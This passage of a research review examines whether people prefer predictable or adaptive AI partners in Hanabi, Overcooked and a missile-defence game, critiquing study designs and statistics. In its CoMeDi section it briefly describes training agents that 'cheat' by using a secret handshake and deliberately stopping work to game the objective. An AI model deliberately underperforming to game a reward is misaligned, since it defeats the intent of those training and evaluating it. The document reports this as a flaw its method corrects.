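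Part of the explanation may be that the 2021 experiment used two kinds of measure. "Comparable" fits some of the ratings people gave after each game, in which novices rated the two agents about the same. The strong preference for SmartBot appeared when people compared the agents directly, and among experienced players.

The follow-up had a less experienced sample. Only 93 of its 241 participants (39%) rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher, and a large group chose 1, the lowest rating. In the 2021 study, 19 of the 29 participants (66%) rated themselves above 5. If experts are the ones who dislike Other-Play, a sample with more beginners would show a smaller gap even with everything else unchanged.

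The follow-up, though larger, is also weaker evidence than the 2021 experiment for comparing SmartBot with Other-Play. Its eight agents make 28 possible pairs, so on average fewer than nine people played with each pair. The researchers added Other-Play late, and it had the fewest participants of any agent, so probably even fewer people played with both it and SmartBot. In the 2021 experiment, all 29 participants played with both.

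### What went with a higher rating?

The researchers calculated how strongly the teamwork rating was correlated with the team's score and with several measures of the agents' behavior. These are the correlations without RandomBot:

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI score | Points the person and the agent earned together | 0.20 |
| Action entropy | How varied the agent's moves are overall | 0.30 |
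| Action-response entropy | How varied the partner's responses to its moves are | 0.32 |
| Context independence | How little the agent's moves depend on the situation | −0.22 |
| Instantaneous coordination | How closely one player's move is tied to the move just before | 0.33 (for a curve) |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | A dominated move | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | A dominated move | 0.06 (not significant) |

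People tended to rate agents higher when they scored more with them, but the correlation was 0.20, so score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Including RandomBot raises the correlation to 0.35, as expected, because RandomBot loses quickly and is obviously a bad partner.

Scores in games between AI agents were a poor guide to people's ratings. Except for RandomBot, nearly all the agents had self-play scores close to the maximum, but people's ratings of agents that averaged 24 or 25 ranged across almost the whole scale. Agents' scores with other types of agent had no significant relationship with ratings (p = 0.37). Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest of these scores, but people rated them poorly.

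### Why did more varied play go with better ratings?

At first sight, the positive correlation with action entropy contradicts the idea that people like predictable partners. It doesn't, because of how the researchers measured entropy. They used the overall mix of an agent's moves:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of its moves that were of type a, such as "play the leftmost card" or "hint red". The measure is about variety across the whole game. It is a different quantity from the entropy of an agent's choice in one particular situation, which is zero for a deterministic agent.

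Suppose an agent plays a card if it knows one that fits, gives a hint if it doesn't and a token is available, and otherwise discards. If it makes each kind of move a third of the time, the entropy is about 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three options. Yet a partner who knows the rule and can see what the agent knows could predict which kind of move it will make every turn. An agent that always discards its oldest card has zero entropy but is useless.

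Better-liked agents used a wider range of moves, which makes sense because a good Hanabi player needs to play cards, discard, and give both color and rank hints as the situation requires. The researchers suggest that higher entropy may reflect a more sophisticated strategy, but they consider the measure too coarse to show which strategy. Game length may also contribute, because when an agent loses early, as HolmesBot tends to, it never reaches the later stages, where different moves become sensible. People also gave better ratings to agents with lower context independence, meaning those whose moves depended more on the state of the game.

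Varied play alone doesn't make people like an agent. People rated RandomBot worst even though its moves are extremely varied, so including it turns the correlation between ratings and action entropy negative.

Entropy also can't explain a preference between SmartBot and Other-Play, because their values are nearly the same (2.727 and 2.737). If people find Other-Play harder to anticipate, the reason must be which moves it makes in which situations, or what people expect it to do, and neither can be inferred from the overall mix of moves.

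### Dominated moves

The researchers also counted how often an agent discarded a card it knew to be playable, and how often it played a card it knew to be unplayable. They call these moves dominated in the short term, meaning they are worse on the current turn whatever the partner does. Discarding a playable card can occasionally make sense over a longer horizon. For example, an expert who sees a second copy of the card in their partner's hand might discard their own to signal that the partner's copy is playable.

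In the researchers' regression, ratings fall by about 9 points for each additional percentage point of moves in which an agent discards a known playable card. Apart from RandomBot, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so a difference of a full percentage point lies outside the data. Across the observed range, the regression implies a rating difference of about 4.5 points.

Participants probably didn't see many of these moves. If an agent makes about 30 moves in a game, it makes about 120 in four games, so at a rate of 0.5%, more than half of its partners would never see it discard a known playable card. The rates also come from games between AI agents, not from the games people played. The moves may bother people who notice them, but the rate could equally be a sign of a broader weakness that people notice more often.

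Ratings were about 0.6 points higher for each percentage point increase in how often an agent played a known playable card. The researchers think this effect is smaller than the one for dominated moves partly because people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. That may be so, but the two slopes are a poor basis for the comparison. The agents differed much more in how often they played known playable cards than in how often they made dominated moves, so a percentage point is a relatively much larger difference for dominated moves.

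The button for questionable moves is a more promising way to study this. If a person flags a discard as soon as it happens, researchers can link the reaction to that discard, which they can't do with an average over thousands of AI games.

### Seven agents, hundreds of ratings

The main statistical problem with these correlations is that each behavioral measure has only one value per agent. Everyone who played with SmartBot, for example, is matched with the same entropy, 2.727. Without RandomBot, each measure has only seven values. Judging by the reported p-values, the tests treated about 400 ratings as separate observations, which makes the evidence about agents look much stronger than it is. A correlation across the seven agents' average ratings would have to be larger than about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

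The seven agents provide fewer than seven independent data points, since several are variants of the same method. The off-belief agents had similar context independence and all had high ratings, so any trait they share will look like something people prefer, whether or not it is why people like them. The curve for instantaneous coordination is particularly unreliable, because fitting a parabola to seven values leaves little data to check the fit.

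Removing a single agent changed one result substantially. Without RandomBot, playing a known unplayable card had no significant relationship with ratings (r = 0.058, p = 0.242). When the researchers also removed HolmesBot, the correlation became negative and significant (r = −0.155, p = 0.003). Removing HolmesBot is defensible because its games were often too short for it to learn that a card was unplayable. But with so few agents, almost every agent has some peculiarity that could justify leaving it out.

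A measure with one value per agent can't explain why two people rated the same agent differently, so its correlation with ratings has a ceiling well below 1. The human-AI score varies from person to person, so its correlation is less limited in this way and isn't directly comparable to the others. The correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 therefore don't show that people care more about variety than about points.

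Another drawback of the teamwork rating is that it can't be used to test whether predictability makes people like a partner more. One of the statements in the rating is about whether the agent was predictable, so a partner that people find predictable automatically gets a higher total. The researchers would have to separate that item from the rest, and even then, someone who is pleased with a partner may give it good marks on everything.

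### Other recent tests in Hanabi

A second group also found higher ratings for a rule-based agent than for a learned one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. Participants found out whether their partner had been human or artificial after the games but before filling in the questionnaires. On a cooperativity scale from 1 to 6, they gave the human partner an average of 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. The two agents differed by 1.22 standard deviations, which is a very large gap. An earlier pilot by Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024), *More than Task Performance*, also suggested that people rate the two kinds of agent differently.

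The result is weak evidence about learned agents in general, because Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers and, unlike Other-Play and the off-belief agents, was not trained to play with unfamiliar partners. Piers follows rules that its programmers derived from human play. Attig and colleagues chose Rainbow because they expected it to do badly. They were validating a questionnaire and needed partners of clearly different quality.

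On the scale item closest to predictability, the human partner and Piers both averaged 3.7, while Rainbow averaged 2.3. So people found the rule-based agent Piers about as predictable as another person. But the 1.4-point gap between Piers and Rainbow on this item equals their average gap across all the items. Participants rated Rainbow worse on nearly every item, so the ratings don't show that predictability was a special problem. Attig and colleagues analyze ratings, and leave it to future studies to link their scales to task performance and error rates.

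*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) measures scores but not people's opinions. It replaces human players with "human proxies", networks that imitate people. The researchers first trained the proxies to copy moves from more than 100,000 two-player games on the site hanab.live, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for straying from human moves. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the human's move 63% of the time. Each agent entered in the challenge plays 1,000 games with the proxies.

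The level 4 off-belief agent scored highest among the agents in the initial two-player results, with 21.04 points, although it had used no human data. The proxies averaged 22.76 when paired with each other. Other-Play averaged 13.91, but its median was 19. Under the challenge's rules, a team that loses its third bomb scores 0, so the gap between mean and median suggests that Other-Play often did well and sometimes failed completely. A human partner could reasonably call such an agent unreliable even after a good game.

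The ranking agrees with the 2025 follow-up, in which people also did better with off-belief agents than with Other-Play agents. But the two studies cover different kinds of partner. Players on hanab.live follow an elaborate set of shared conventions, while many of the follow-up's participants had never played Hanabi before. Games with proxies also can't measure which agents people would rather play with. Dizdarević and colleagues call games with real people the ultimate test of their proxies and leave them for future work.

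The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, without training it specifically for Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, and 9.91 when the prompt described the human conventions. In both cases, at least half of its games ended in failure with a score of 0. In the three-player game it scored 14.62 points, the best result among the agents that had not trained on the full set of human games, but the researchers had no off-belief agent to test there. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, and models have improved so much since its release that these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

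*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) likewise evaluates language models by their scores over 1,200 games. In an earlier test with real people, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), agents trained to play more like humans outscored human experts when both were paired with unfamiliar players. To find out whether people would also choose a high-scoring agent like these over a simpler, more familiar one, an experiment would have to record both the score and the choice, as the two studies by Siu and colleagues did.

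## Which AI partners do people prefer in Overcooked?

In Overcooked, people have mostly preferred the partner with which their team delivered the most soup. Six studies from 2021 to 2026 had people cook with several learned agents and collected both scores and opinions. None found that players, on average across kitchens, favored a lower-scoring agent over the top scorer. The studies don't repeat the Hanabi comparison of SmartBot and Other-Play, because none included a rule-based agent. But they are relevant to the stronger claim that people will give up points for a partner they can predict.

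### Training with beginners and experts

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, wanted an agent that could cook with strangers without ever having trained on human games. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), has two stages:

1. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents start from different random networks, so they can settle on different routes and pots. The researchers keep three versions of each agent: untrained, half as good as its final version, and fully trained.
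2. They then train a new agent with partners picked at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

The new agent did much worse when the researchers left the weaker versions out of its training. Its deliveries with a network that imitates human play fell from 10.6 soups per game to 4.7, and its deliveries with an untrained partner fell from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent that trains only with experts rarely encounters a partner who stands still, and the human players stood still for much of each game.

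The study compared FCP with three other agents. One learned through self-play and one through population play, in which 32 agents learn by playing with one another. The third learned through behavioral cloning play (BCP), a method from Carroll and colleagues in which an agent trains with an imitation of a human player.

The 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games across the five standard kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned $0.10 per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game.

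Teams delivered more soups with FCP than with any of the other three agents (p < 0.001 in each case), and participants preferred FCP to all three. The preference over BCP was only just significant (p = 0.047). There was less data on preferences than on scores, since every game produced a score but participants were asked for a preference only after every second game.

FCP's deliveries were similar to or better than those of the other agents in every kitchen, but participants sometimes preferred another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. This may be because the chefs in both kitchens work in separate areas and can't block each other, so FCP's skill at moving around people helps less. Chance could also explain these preferences, because they come from small subsets of the data.

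Strouse and colleagues also found that in kitchens with two pots, FCP used its favorite pot only about 55.5% of the time, close to the rate for humans. The other agents strongly favored one pot, so for anyone who knew which one, their next delivery was easier to predict than FCP's. Since people still preferred FCP, regular habits alone are not enough to make people like a partner, at least when the partner is also less productive.

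The players' comments suggest that they valued both flexibility and steadiness. One complained that some partners "did not adapt well to what I was doing or they were chaotic", and couldn't find a way to adapt to them either. Another noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got stuck until the person moved. But this player also liked it when a partner would choose a role and "stick with it, allowing me to take the other role". A fixed role is predictable, which suits a person willing to do the rest of the work.

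One comparison in this study resembles the 2021 Hanabi result with SmartBot, where people also favored the agent whose development drew on how people play, at a similar score. Participants preferred BCP to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although deliveries with the two did not differ significantly. BCP had trained with an imitation of human play, which pauses and hesitates as people do. But the study didn't measure whether BCP was easier to predict, so the result supports a preference for something about human-oriented training, and only indirectly a preference for predictability.

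It is also unclear how much FCP adapts to the kind of partner it has. Its network has a memory of the game so far, and it trained with partners of very different skill, so identifying the kind of partner would have helped it score. But an agent can also move around a person just by reacting to where the person is standing, and the behavioral analysis doesn't separate that from adapting to the kind of partner.

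### COLE, MEP and the counterclockwise route

Li and colleagues argued that a varied set of training partners is not enough. An agent can raise its average score by getting better with easy partners while it continues to fail with difficult ones. Their method, Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), concentrates on the difficult ones. In each round of training:

1. The program records the average score w(a, b) for every pair of agents a and b in the population.
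2. It works out which agents the others do badly with. For this it uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members according to what each adds.
3. It trains a new agent s, drawing the hardest partners most often. The aim is to increase w(s, s) + E[w(s, p)], where p is a partner drawn in this way. About a quarter of the training games are self-play, and the rest are with these partners.
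4. It adds the new agent to the population and starts again, for 60 to 80 rounds depending on the kitchen.

Its strongest rival was an agent from maximum entropy population training (MEP). MEP is similar to FCP, but its training partners get an extra reward for behaving differently from one another. The final agent then trains more with the partners it coordinates with poorly.

In the human study, each of the 130 students played in all five kitchens with COLE and with one of four other agents: MEP, FCP, a self-play agent, or one from population-based training (PBT), an older method in which a group of agents learn together. More than half the students had never played Overcooked, and only seven considered themselves experts. These are the average answers to the final comparison, on a scale where 1 is the strongest preference for COLE and 0.5 is indifference:

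| COLE compared with | Which cooperates more fluently? | Which did you prefer playing with? | Which did you understand better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PBT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Participants answered on a seven-point scale, so the 0.68 for MEP measures the average strength of their preference, not whether 68% of them chose COLE. Each row is based on only about 32 people. Still, the results all favor COLE, and in three kitchens (Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages) it also beat all four rivals in both score and the ratings players gave after each game.

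Coordination Ring was the exception. MEP did slightly better than COLE there, and players rated MEP slightly higher for teamwork, contribution and clear intentions. Li and colleagues examined the recorded games and found that MEP always went around the ring counterclockwise. Players noticed this and adapted to it. COLE varied its route with the situation, which led to more conflicts.

This is the best example in Overcooked of a predictable partner beating a more flexible one. It shows that a fixed route can help the team, and that people liked the partner they did better with. It does not show that people prefer a lower scorer, because MEP had the higher score in that kitchen.

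Li and colleagues say, rather harshly, that MEP's predictability led to "misconceptions" in participants' answers about its contribution and intentions, since it only followed a fixed route. But the players were right that they understood where MEP was going and that the team did well. An agent that stays out of its partner's way by always turning left contributes something, even if it would do the same with any partner.

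Tests with simulated humans may underestimate predictable agents, because they leave out people's ability to adapt. When paired with a network trained to imitate human players, COLE scored higher than MEP in all five kitchens, but with real people, MEP scored higher in Coordination Ring. The likely reason is that a person can learn MEP's route within a lap or two, while the network keeps playing as before.

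COLE was probably not adaptive in the strict sense, because the network that Li and colleagues describe has no memory. It could respond to the current state of the kitchen but not to what a player had done earlier. MEP also shows that training with varied partners doesn't necessarily make an agent's own behavior varied.

### Preparing for several conventions

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, took the stricter view that two conventions differ in a useful sense only if mixing them lowers the score. Two chefs who take different routes to the onions but divide the work in the same way don't meet this standard, because they can swap partners without lowering the score.

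Their method, CoMeDi, trains eight conventions one after another. Each new convention π is trained to minimize

−J(π, π) + αJ(π, π\*) − βJ_M(π, π\*),

where J is the expected score and π\* is the earlier convention that works best with π. The first term rewards π for playing well with itself, and the second penalizes it for playing well with π\*. With only these two terms, agents learn to cheat. One might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game as a secret handshake, and if its partner doesn't respond correctly, stop working to keep the score low. The two conventions would then look different even if they divide the work in the same way.

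The third term, J_M, prevents this. It is the score in games that begin with a random mixture of moves from both conventions and then switch, without warning, to ordinary self-play. An agent that has stopped working after a failed handshake loses points after the switch, so it learns to keep cooperating. Finally, the researchers train one agent to play well with itself and to imitate all eight conventions.

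They compared this agent with three others: a self-play agent, an agent trained with statistically varied partners (ADAP), and a version of CoMeDi without the third term (XP). Twenty-five people played two 40-second games with each agent in each of two kitchens. These are the average numbers of soups:

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| XP | 2.48 | 4.28 |
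| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi scored significantly higher than the others in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, teams also did better with CoMeDi than a separate group of eight people did with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The expert's teams averaged 3.25 soups.

CoMeDi also had the best ratings on all eight survey statements in Coordination Ring. The statements covered whether the agent followed the player's lead, blocked the player, made reasonable moves and earned the player's trust, and whether the player would want to work with it again. One player wrote that CoMeDi "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". Players complained that the self-play and ADAP agents blocked them or stood around doing nothing.

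CoMeDi's network had no memory either, so it couldn't have been learning that player's habits. It had practiced several ways of dividing the work, and the positions of the players and the food usually showed which one applied. People may well describe an agent as adaptive if it does the right thing in each situation, whether or not it has learned anything about them. But another player reported getting into a flow "which the AI breaks after a while", and Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the agent not remembering the convention the two had established.

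The researchers also checked which conventions people used. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 players were closest to convention 1, which was the same as the plain self-play policy, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. No player kept to one convention throughout, so an agent trained only on the most common one soon faced unfamiliar situations. A good partner therefore has to follow the usual human convention and also cope when the human departs from it.

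### Steering the team toward what works

The agents so far try to fit in with whatever the human does. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, also trained an agent to pull the team toward ways of working that had scored well before. They call the method influence-based team steering (IBTS), and it has three stages:

1. Teams of agents train together. An agent gets an extra reward if its action makes it more likely that a teammate will soon make the move that changes the kitchen most. Putting an onion within a teammate's reach could count, for instance. A second bonus encourages different teams to work differently.
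2. A network learns to recognize these teams from their recent moves. For a game in progress with history h, it estimates the probability p(m) that the play resembles that of team m.
3. The final agent trains with partners from these teams. If S(m) is team m's score on a scale from 0 to 1, then Q(h) = Σ p(m)S(m) estimates how good the current way of playing is. The agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps.

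The final agent takes the recognition network's interpretation of the game as an input, so it adapts to what the team has been doing, but it doesn't simply follow the human. In principle, such an agent could annoy people by pushing them out of their preferred routine, even if the score went up.

Sheng and Paleja tested it with 30 people. Ten played alone with the agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with it. Everyone also played with MEP and GAMMA, an agent whose training partners come from a generative model of how teammates behave. The three kitchens were Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, where the team has to pass ingredients along a chain to reach a pot.

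With one human, teams in the Pipeline kitchen averaged 251.4 points with IBTS, 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. With two humans, teams in Forced Coordination averaged 479.1 with IBTS, 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA. IBTS's advantage over both MEP and GAMMA was statistically significant in these two settings, but not in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. With ten teams per condition, only fairly large or very consistent differences would be statistically significant.

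Participants also rated each agent on fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance. Sheng and Paleja say IBTS was generally rated favorably compared with the other two agents. They conclude only that its higher scores did not come with substantially worse opinions of the teammate. Participants answered the questionnaire once per agent, after playing in all three kitchens, so their ratings can't show whether they liked IBTS more in the kitchens where it helped most.

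In the three-player games, people still trusted the other human more than any of the agents, so a better score evidently doesn't remove that gap. The games had no time pressure, because they advanced only after every player had chosen an action. The study is therefore less comparable with the others, in which a person who hesitates loses time.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination*, found a way to make ordinary self-play work much better with people. Their agent, CEC, trains only with copies of itself, but in a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. Because the pots and onions are in different places each game, a private rule such as "I take the top pot" is of little use, and the agent has to learn more general habits of working together. Jha and colleagues report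 that CEC did better with real people than other competitive agents, both quantitatively and qualitatively.

This means self-play may have failed partly because the agents only ever saw one kitchen and could memorize a routine for it. The usual explanation is that they lacked different partners.

But training in varied kitchens doesn't completely remove private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested CEC in a simple game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. CEC scored about half as much as their own agent when the goal locations were new and the partner was unfamiliar. They also found that, in the same position in Coordination Ring, CEC agents from some training runs preferred to set off clockwise and those from others counterclockwise.

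Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), uses these differences. It is essentially FCP carried out across many kitchens. Several CEC agents, at early, middle and late stages of training, serve as partners for a new agent, which aims to maximize

E[S(π_c, π_p; m)] − λL.

Here S is the team's score when the new agent π_c plays with a random partner π_p in a random kitchen m. L measures the agent's error in predicting the next state of the game, and λ sets the weight of this error. To predict the next state well, the agent has to anticipate what its partner will do, so the second term pushes it to learn about partners as well as kitchens.

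There is good evidence that CECP adapts to its partner. The agent's memory contains information about the partner's skill, and this information becomes more accurate as the game goes on. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the nearest pot has one onion in it, and the pot further up has two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot and leave the partner to bring the last onion, but with a weak partner it tends to go to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. The kitchen is in the same state both times, so the different choice must come from what the agent has seen its partner do.

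In the human study, 73 people each played with six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents were CECP, CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which gets a reward in training for identifying its partner. CECP had the highest average score. Players also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

This result is the clearest counterexample to the idea that people dislike adaptive partners, since the agent demonstrably adapted, people noticed, and they found it less frustrating than the others. CECP was also at a disadvantage because it and CEC had never trained in either of the two test kitchens, while the other four agents had trained specifically for them. Zhang and colleagues drew each participant's partner at random from eight separately trained agents of the same type, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run.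 The 2021 Hanabi study used only one agent of each type.

It is less clear which part of the training people were responding to. CECP's training partners were less varied than those of FCP, MEP and CoMeDi in both test kitchens, measured by how differently they act in the same situation, so more variety among partners can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues showed that removing the prediction task lowers the score with other AI agents, but they didn't test that version with people.

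### Did people find the best partners consistent?

Two of the surveys asked players to rate the statement that the agent "was consistent in its actions". This is about as close as these studies come to measuring predictability. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, players in Coordination Ring rated CoMeDi highest on this statement and on everything else, including following their lead. These ratings suggest that players can see a partner as both consistent and responsive.

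The consistency item is ambiguous, though. One player called the self-play agent "consistenly bad" and may have rated it high for consistency, but others could easily have read the word as praise and given a bad agent a low rating. When one agent gets the best rating on all eight statements, it is hard to tell whether people judged its consistency separately or were just pleased with it.

Zhang and colleagues used the same statement and another about whether the player enjoyed the game. They claim an advantage for CECP on adaptability, frustration and interference, but not on consistency or enjoyment. They also didn't ask people to choose between agents. So their evidence that people found CECP less frustrating is stronger than their evidence that people preferred it.

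The other surveys help little on this point. Sheng and Paleja asked whether the agent's actions were "reliable and predictable", which combines two properties, and they report the answers as part of an average for trust. Li and colleagues asked whether participants understood the agent's intentions, which is closer to legibility. Strouse and colleagues asked only for a preference.

### Score and preference compared

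| Study | Highest score with people | Best opinions | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, all agents | FCP | FCP | Yes, with some exceptions in two kitchens |
| Strouse and colleagues, BCP and population play only | No significant difference | BCP | Equal scores did not mean equal preference |
| Li and colleagues, overall | COLE in three of five kitchens | COLE | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, Coordination Ring | MEP, slightly | MEP, slightly | Yes |
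| Sarkar and colleagues | CoMeDi | CoMeDi | Yes |
| Jha and colleagues | CEC | CEC | Yes |
| Sheng and Paleja | IBTS, significantly in two of six settings | IBTS, generally | Mostly |
| Zhang and colleagues | CECP | CECP on adaptability, frustration and interference | Yes, but with no direct choice between agents |

This strong agreement doesn't show that people care only about the score, because an agent that stands in a doorway both lowers the score and irritates the player. To separate the effects of score and predictability, a study would need agents that score the same but differ in how predictable they are, or a predictable agent that scores lower. Experiments with partners that people can control come closer to this. Among the studies here, only the comparison of BCP with population play has roughly equal scores, and people still had a preference.

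The top agent in each study was also the researchers' own new method. They had good reason to tune it carefully, and they chose which agents to compare it with. Players favored FCP in 2021 but clearly preferred COLE to it two years later. CoMeDi was the best of four agents in one study and one of the five that CECP outscored in a later one. "Preferred" in these studies therefore means preferred to the other agents in the same experiment.

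Payment may also have made people more likely to prefer higher-scoring partners. Strouse and colleagues paid players for every soup, and Li and colleagues paid a bonus for reaching a target in each kitchen, so a partner that delivered more soup earned the player more money. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, only the top scorer won extra money, so a few more points earned most players nothing extra.

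### Why might Overcooked differ from Hanabi?

The first reason is that both players in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, including what the other is carrying, so a person can usually tell what a partner is doing even if they didn't expect it. For example, if a partner carries an onion toward a pot, they are probably going to put it in. In Hanabi, by contrast, players depend on hints even to know what they are holding.

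Players also use conventions for different purposes in the two games. Sarkar and colleagues point out that conventions communicate hidden information in Hanabi and divide up the work in Overcooked. A misread hint in Hanabi can be worse than no hint, while an onion in the pot is useful whatever the chef meant by it. Overcooked does have arbitrary conventions, such as which way to walk around the ring, but a person can learn that one by watching a single lap.

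Mistakes also usually do less damage in Overcooked than in Hanabi. In Strouse and colleagues' version, players make five moves per second, so a collision that wastes ten moves lasts two seconds. A person can end the collision by giving way, but two AI agents may stay stuck for longer. In a game that Li and colleagues show, a variant of COLE trained without any self-play and another agent blocked each other for about 11 seconds. In Hanabi, a discarded card never comes back, and a third wrong play ends the game. One strange move by a partner can ruin several minutes of careful work, which probably makes unpredictability much harder to forgive.

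The players also differed in experience. Most participants in the 2021 Hanabi study were experienced, and the experienced players were the ones who disliked Other-Play. Of the 130 people in Li and colleagues' study, 98 had never played Overcooked or didn't consider themselves skilled at it. People without firm habits have fewer expectations for a partner to violate. None of the six studies tested whether experienced Overcooked players, who have their own routines for each kitchen, would be as tolerant of a partner with different routines.

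## Does predictability itself make people like a partner more?

A few experiments, unlike the Overcooked comparisons, come close to varying a partner's predictability while keeping its skill the same. People trusted a partner more if its errors followed a pattern, but they also scored higher with that partner. In the experiment that best separates predictability from the score, people found one partner much more predictable but enjoyed working with it hardly any more.

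### Errors in a fixed direction

Researchers at the University of Strathclyde built a real-time game in which missiles fall toward a row of cities. The player and an agent share one crosshair. The agent moves it to the next target, but the player can take over at any time, and only the player can fire. *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020) first reported an experiment with the game. *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller account of the same 30 participants, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

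Four of the agents had imperfect aim, and a fifth aimed perfectly. Two of the four always missed in the same direction for a given participant, such as above and to the right of the missile, though the size of the miss varied. The other two missed in random directions. Each pair had one accurate and one inaccurate agent. In simulations without a human, the accurate agents destroyed about 70% of the missiles and the inaccurate ones about 30%. At each accuracy level, the predictable and unpredictable agents did not differ significantly. (One passage in both papers mixes up which agents were accurate, but the results make it clear.)

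The participants, mostly postgraduate students, played three 90-second rounds with each agent and three alone. The missiles came faster each round. After each round with an agent, participants rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. After each agent, they also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding and frustrating a task was. These are the averages:

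| Partner | Missiles destroyed | Seconds the player steered, per round | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | None | None |
| Accurate, predictable errors | 82% | 5.3 | 7.82 | 9.64 |
| Accurate, random errors | 72% | 10.6 | 6.28 | 11.57 |
| Inaccurate, predictable errors | 60% | 24.2 | 2.16 | 14.62 |
| Inaccurate, random errors | 58% | 27.7 | 2.17 | 15.47 |
| Perfect aim | 98% | 1.0 | 10.61 | 4.79 |

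With the accurate agents, predictable errors were better on every measure. People trusted the predictable agent more (p = 0.0011, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations), took over from it for about half as long, found the work less demanding and destroyed more missiles with it. The two agents were about equally good on their own, so the extra hits must have come from how people worked with them. A player who knows that the crosshair always ends up too high and too far right can correct it with the same small movement each time.

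This is good evidence that predictability can improve a team's results, but weaker evidence that people value it for its own sake. Participants may have trusted the agent more only because the team was doing better. Daronnat and colleagues matched the agents' scores but not the teams', and they didn't test whether the difference in trust remains after controlling for team score.

With the inaccurate agents, predictable errors made no difference to trust and reduced workload slightly (p = 0.047). The researchers conclude that people distrust an unreliable agent whether or not it is predictable. But the participants don't seem to have noticed that one of these agents was more predictable. Daronnat's doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2021), includes ratings of the statement that the system was "very unpredictable".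 The inaccurate agent with a fixed direction of error averaged 5.80 and the one with random errors 5.53, so if anything people found the fixed-direction agent less predictable. That agent's misses were probably so large and varied that knowing their direction didn't help much. The accurate agents were rated as expected, averaging 3.33 with a fixed direction of error and 4.17 with random errors.

The thesis also reports the experiment's only direct measure of liking, ratings of the statement "I enjoy interacting with the system". The accurate agent averaged 5.20 with predictable errors and 4.53 with random ones, apparently on a seven-point scale. The inaccurate agent averaged 1.87 with predictable errors and 2.03 with random ones. Daronnat doesn't test these differences, but accuracy clearly affected enjoyment much more than the pattern of errors did.

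### Errors of different kinds

The same group then asked whether it matters how an agent fails. In *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2020), 24 people played the missile game with four agents. A baseline agent destroyed about 80% of the missiles in simulations. The other three normally aimed as well as the baseline, but each developed a fault for 30 seconds in every two one-minute rounds:

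- The agent with "mistakes" swung back and forth between targets without ever quite reaching one.
- The agent with "lapses" stopped moving.
- The agent with "slips" kept aiming, but so badly that it hardly hit anything.

The three faulty agents did about equally well in simulations. People trusted them about equally too, but less than the baseline, which had no such fault. Average trust was 64 for the baseline, 45 for the agent that made mistakes, 44 for the one with lapses and 47 for the one with slips, on what appears to be a 100-point scale.

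It made more difference to how people worked. They steered for about 15 seconds per round with the indecisive agent and about 13 with each of the other two faulty agents. They corrected the inaccurate agent most often, but for shorter periods, so which fault reduced reliance more depends on the measure. On a combined measure of missiles destroyed and shots wasted, teams did slightly better with the agent that stopped than with the indecisive one (0.73 and 0.70, p = 0.044). They even did slightly better with it than with the baseline (0.71, p = 0.048), perhaps because players pay attention when an agent has obviously stopped. Daronnat recommends that an agent that is likely to fail should give no input rather than indecisive or inaccurate input.

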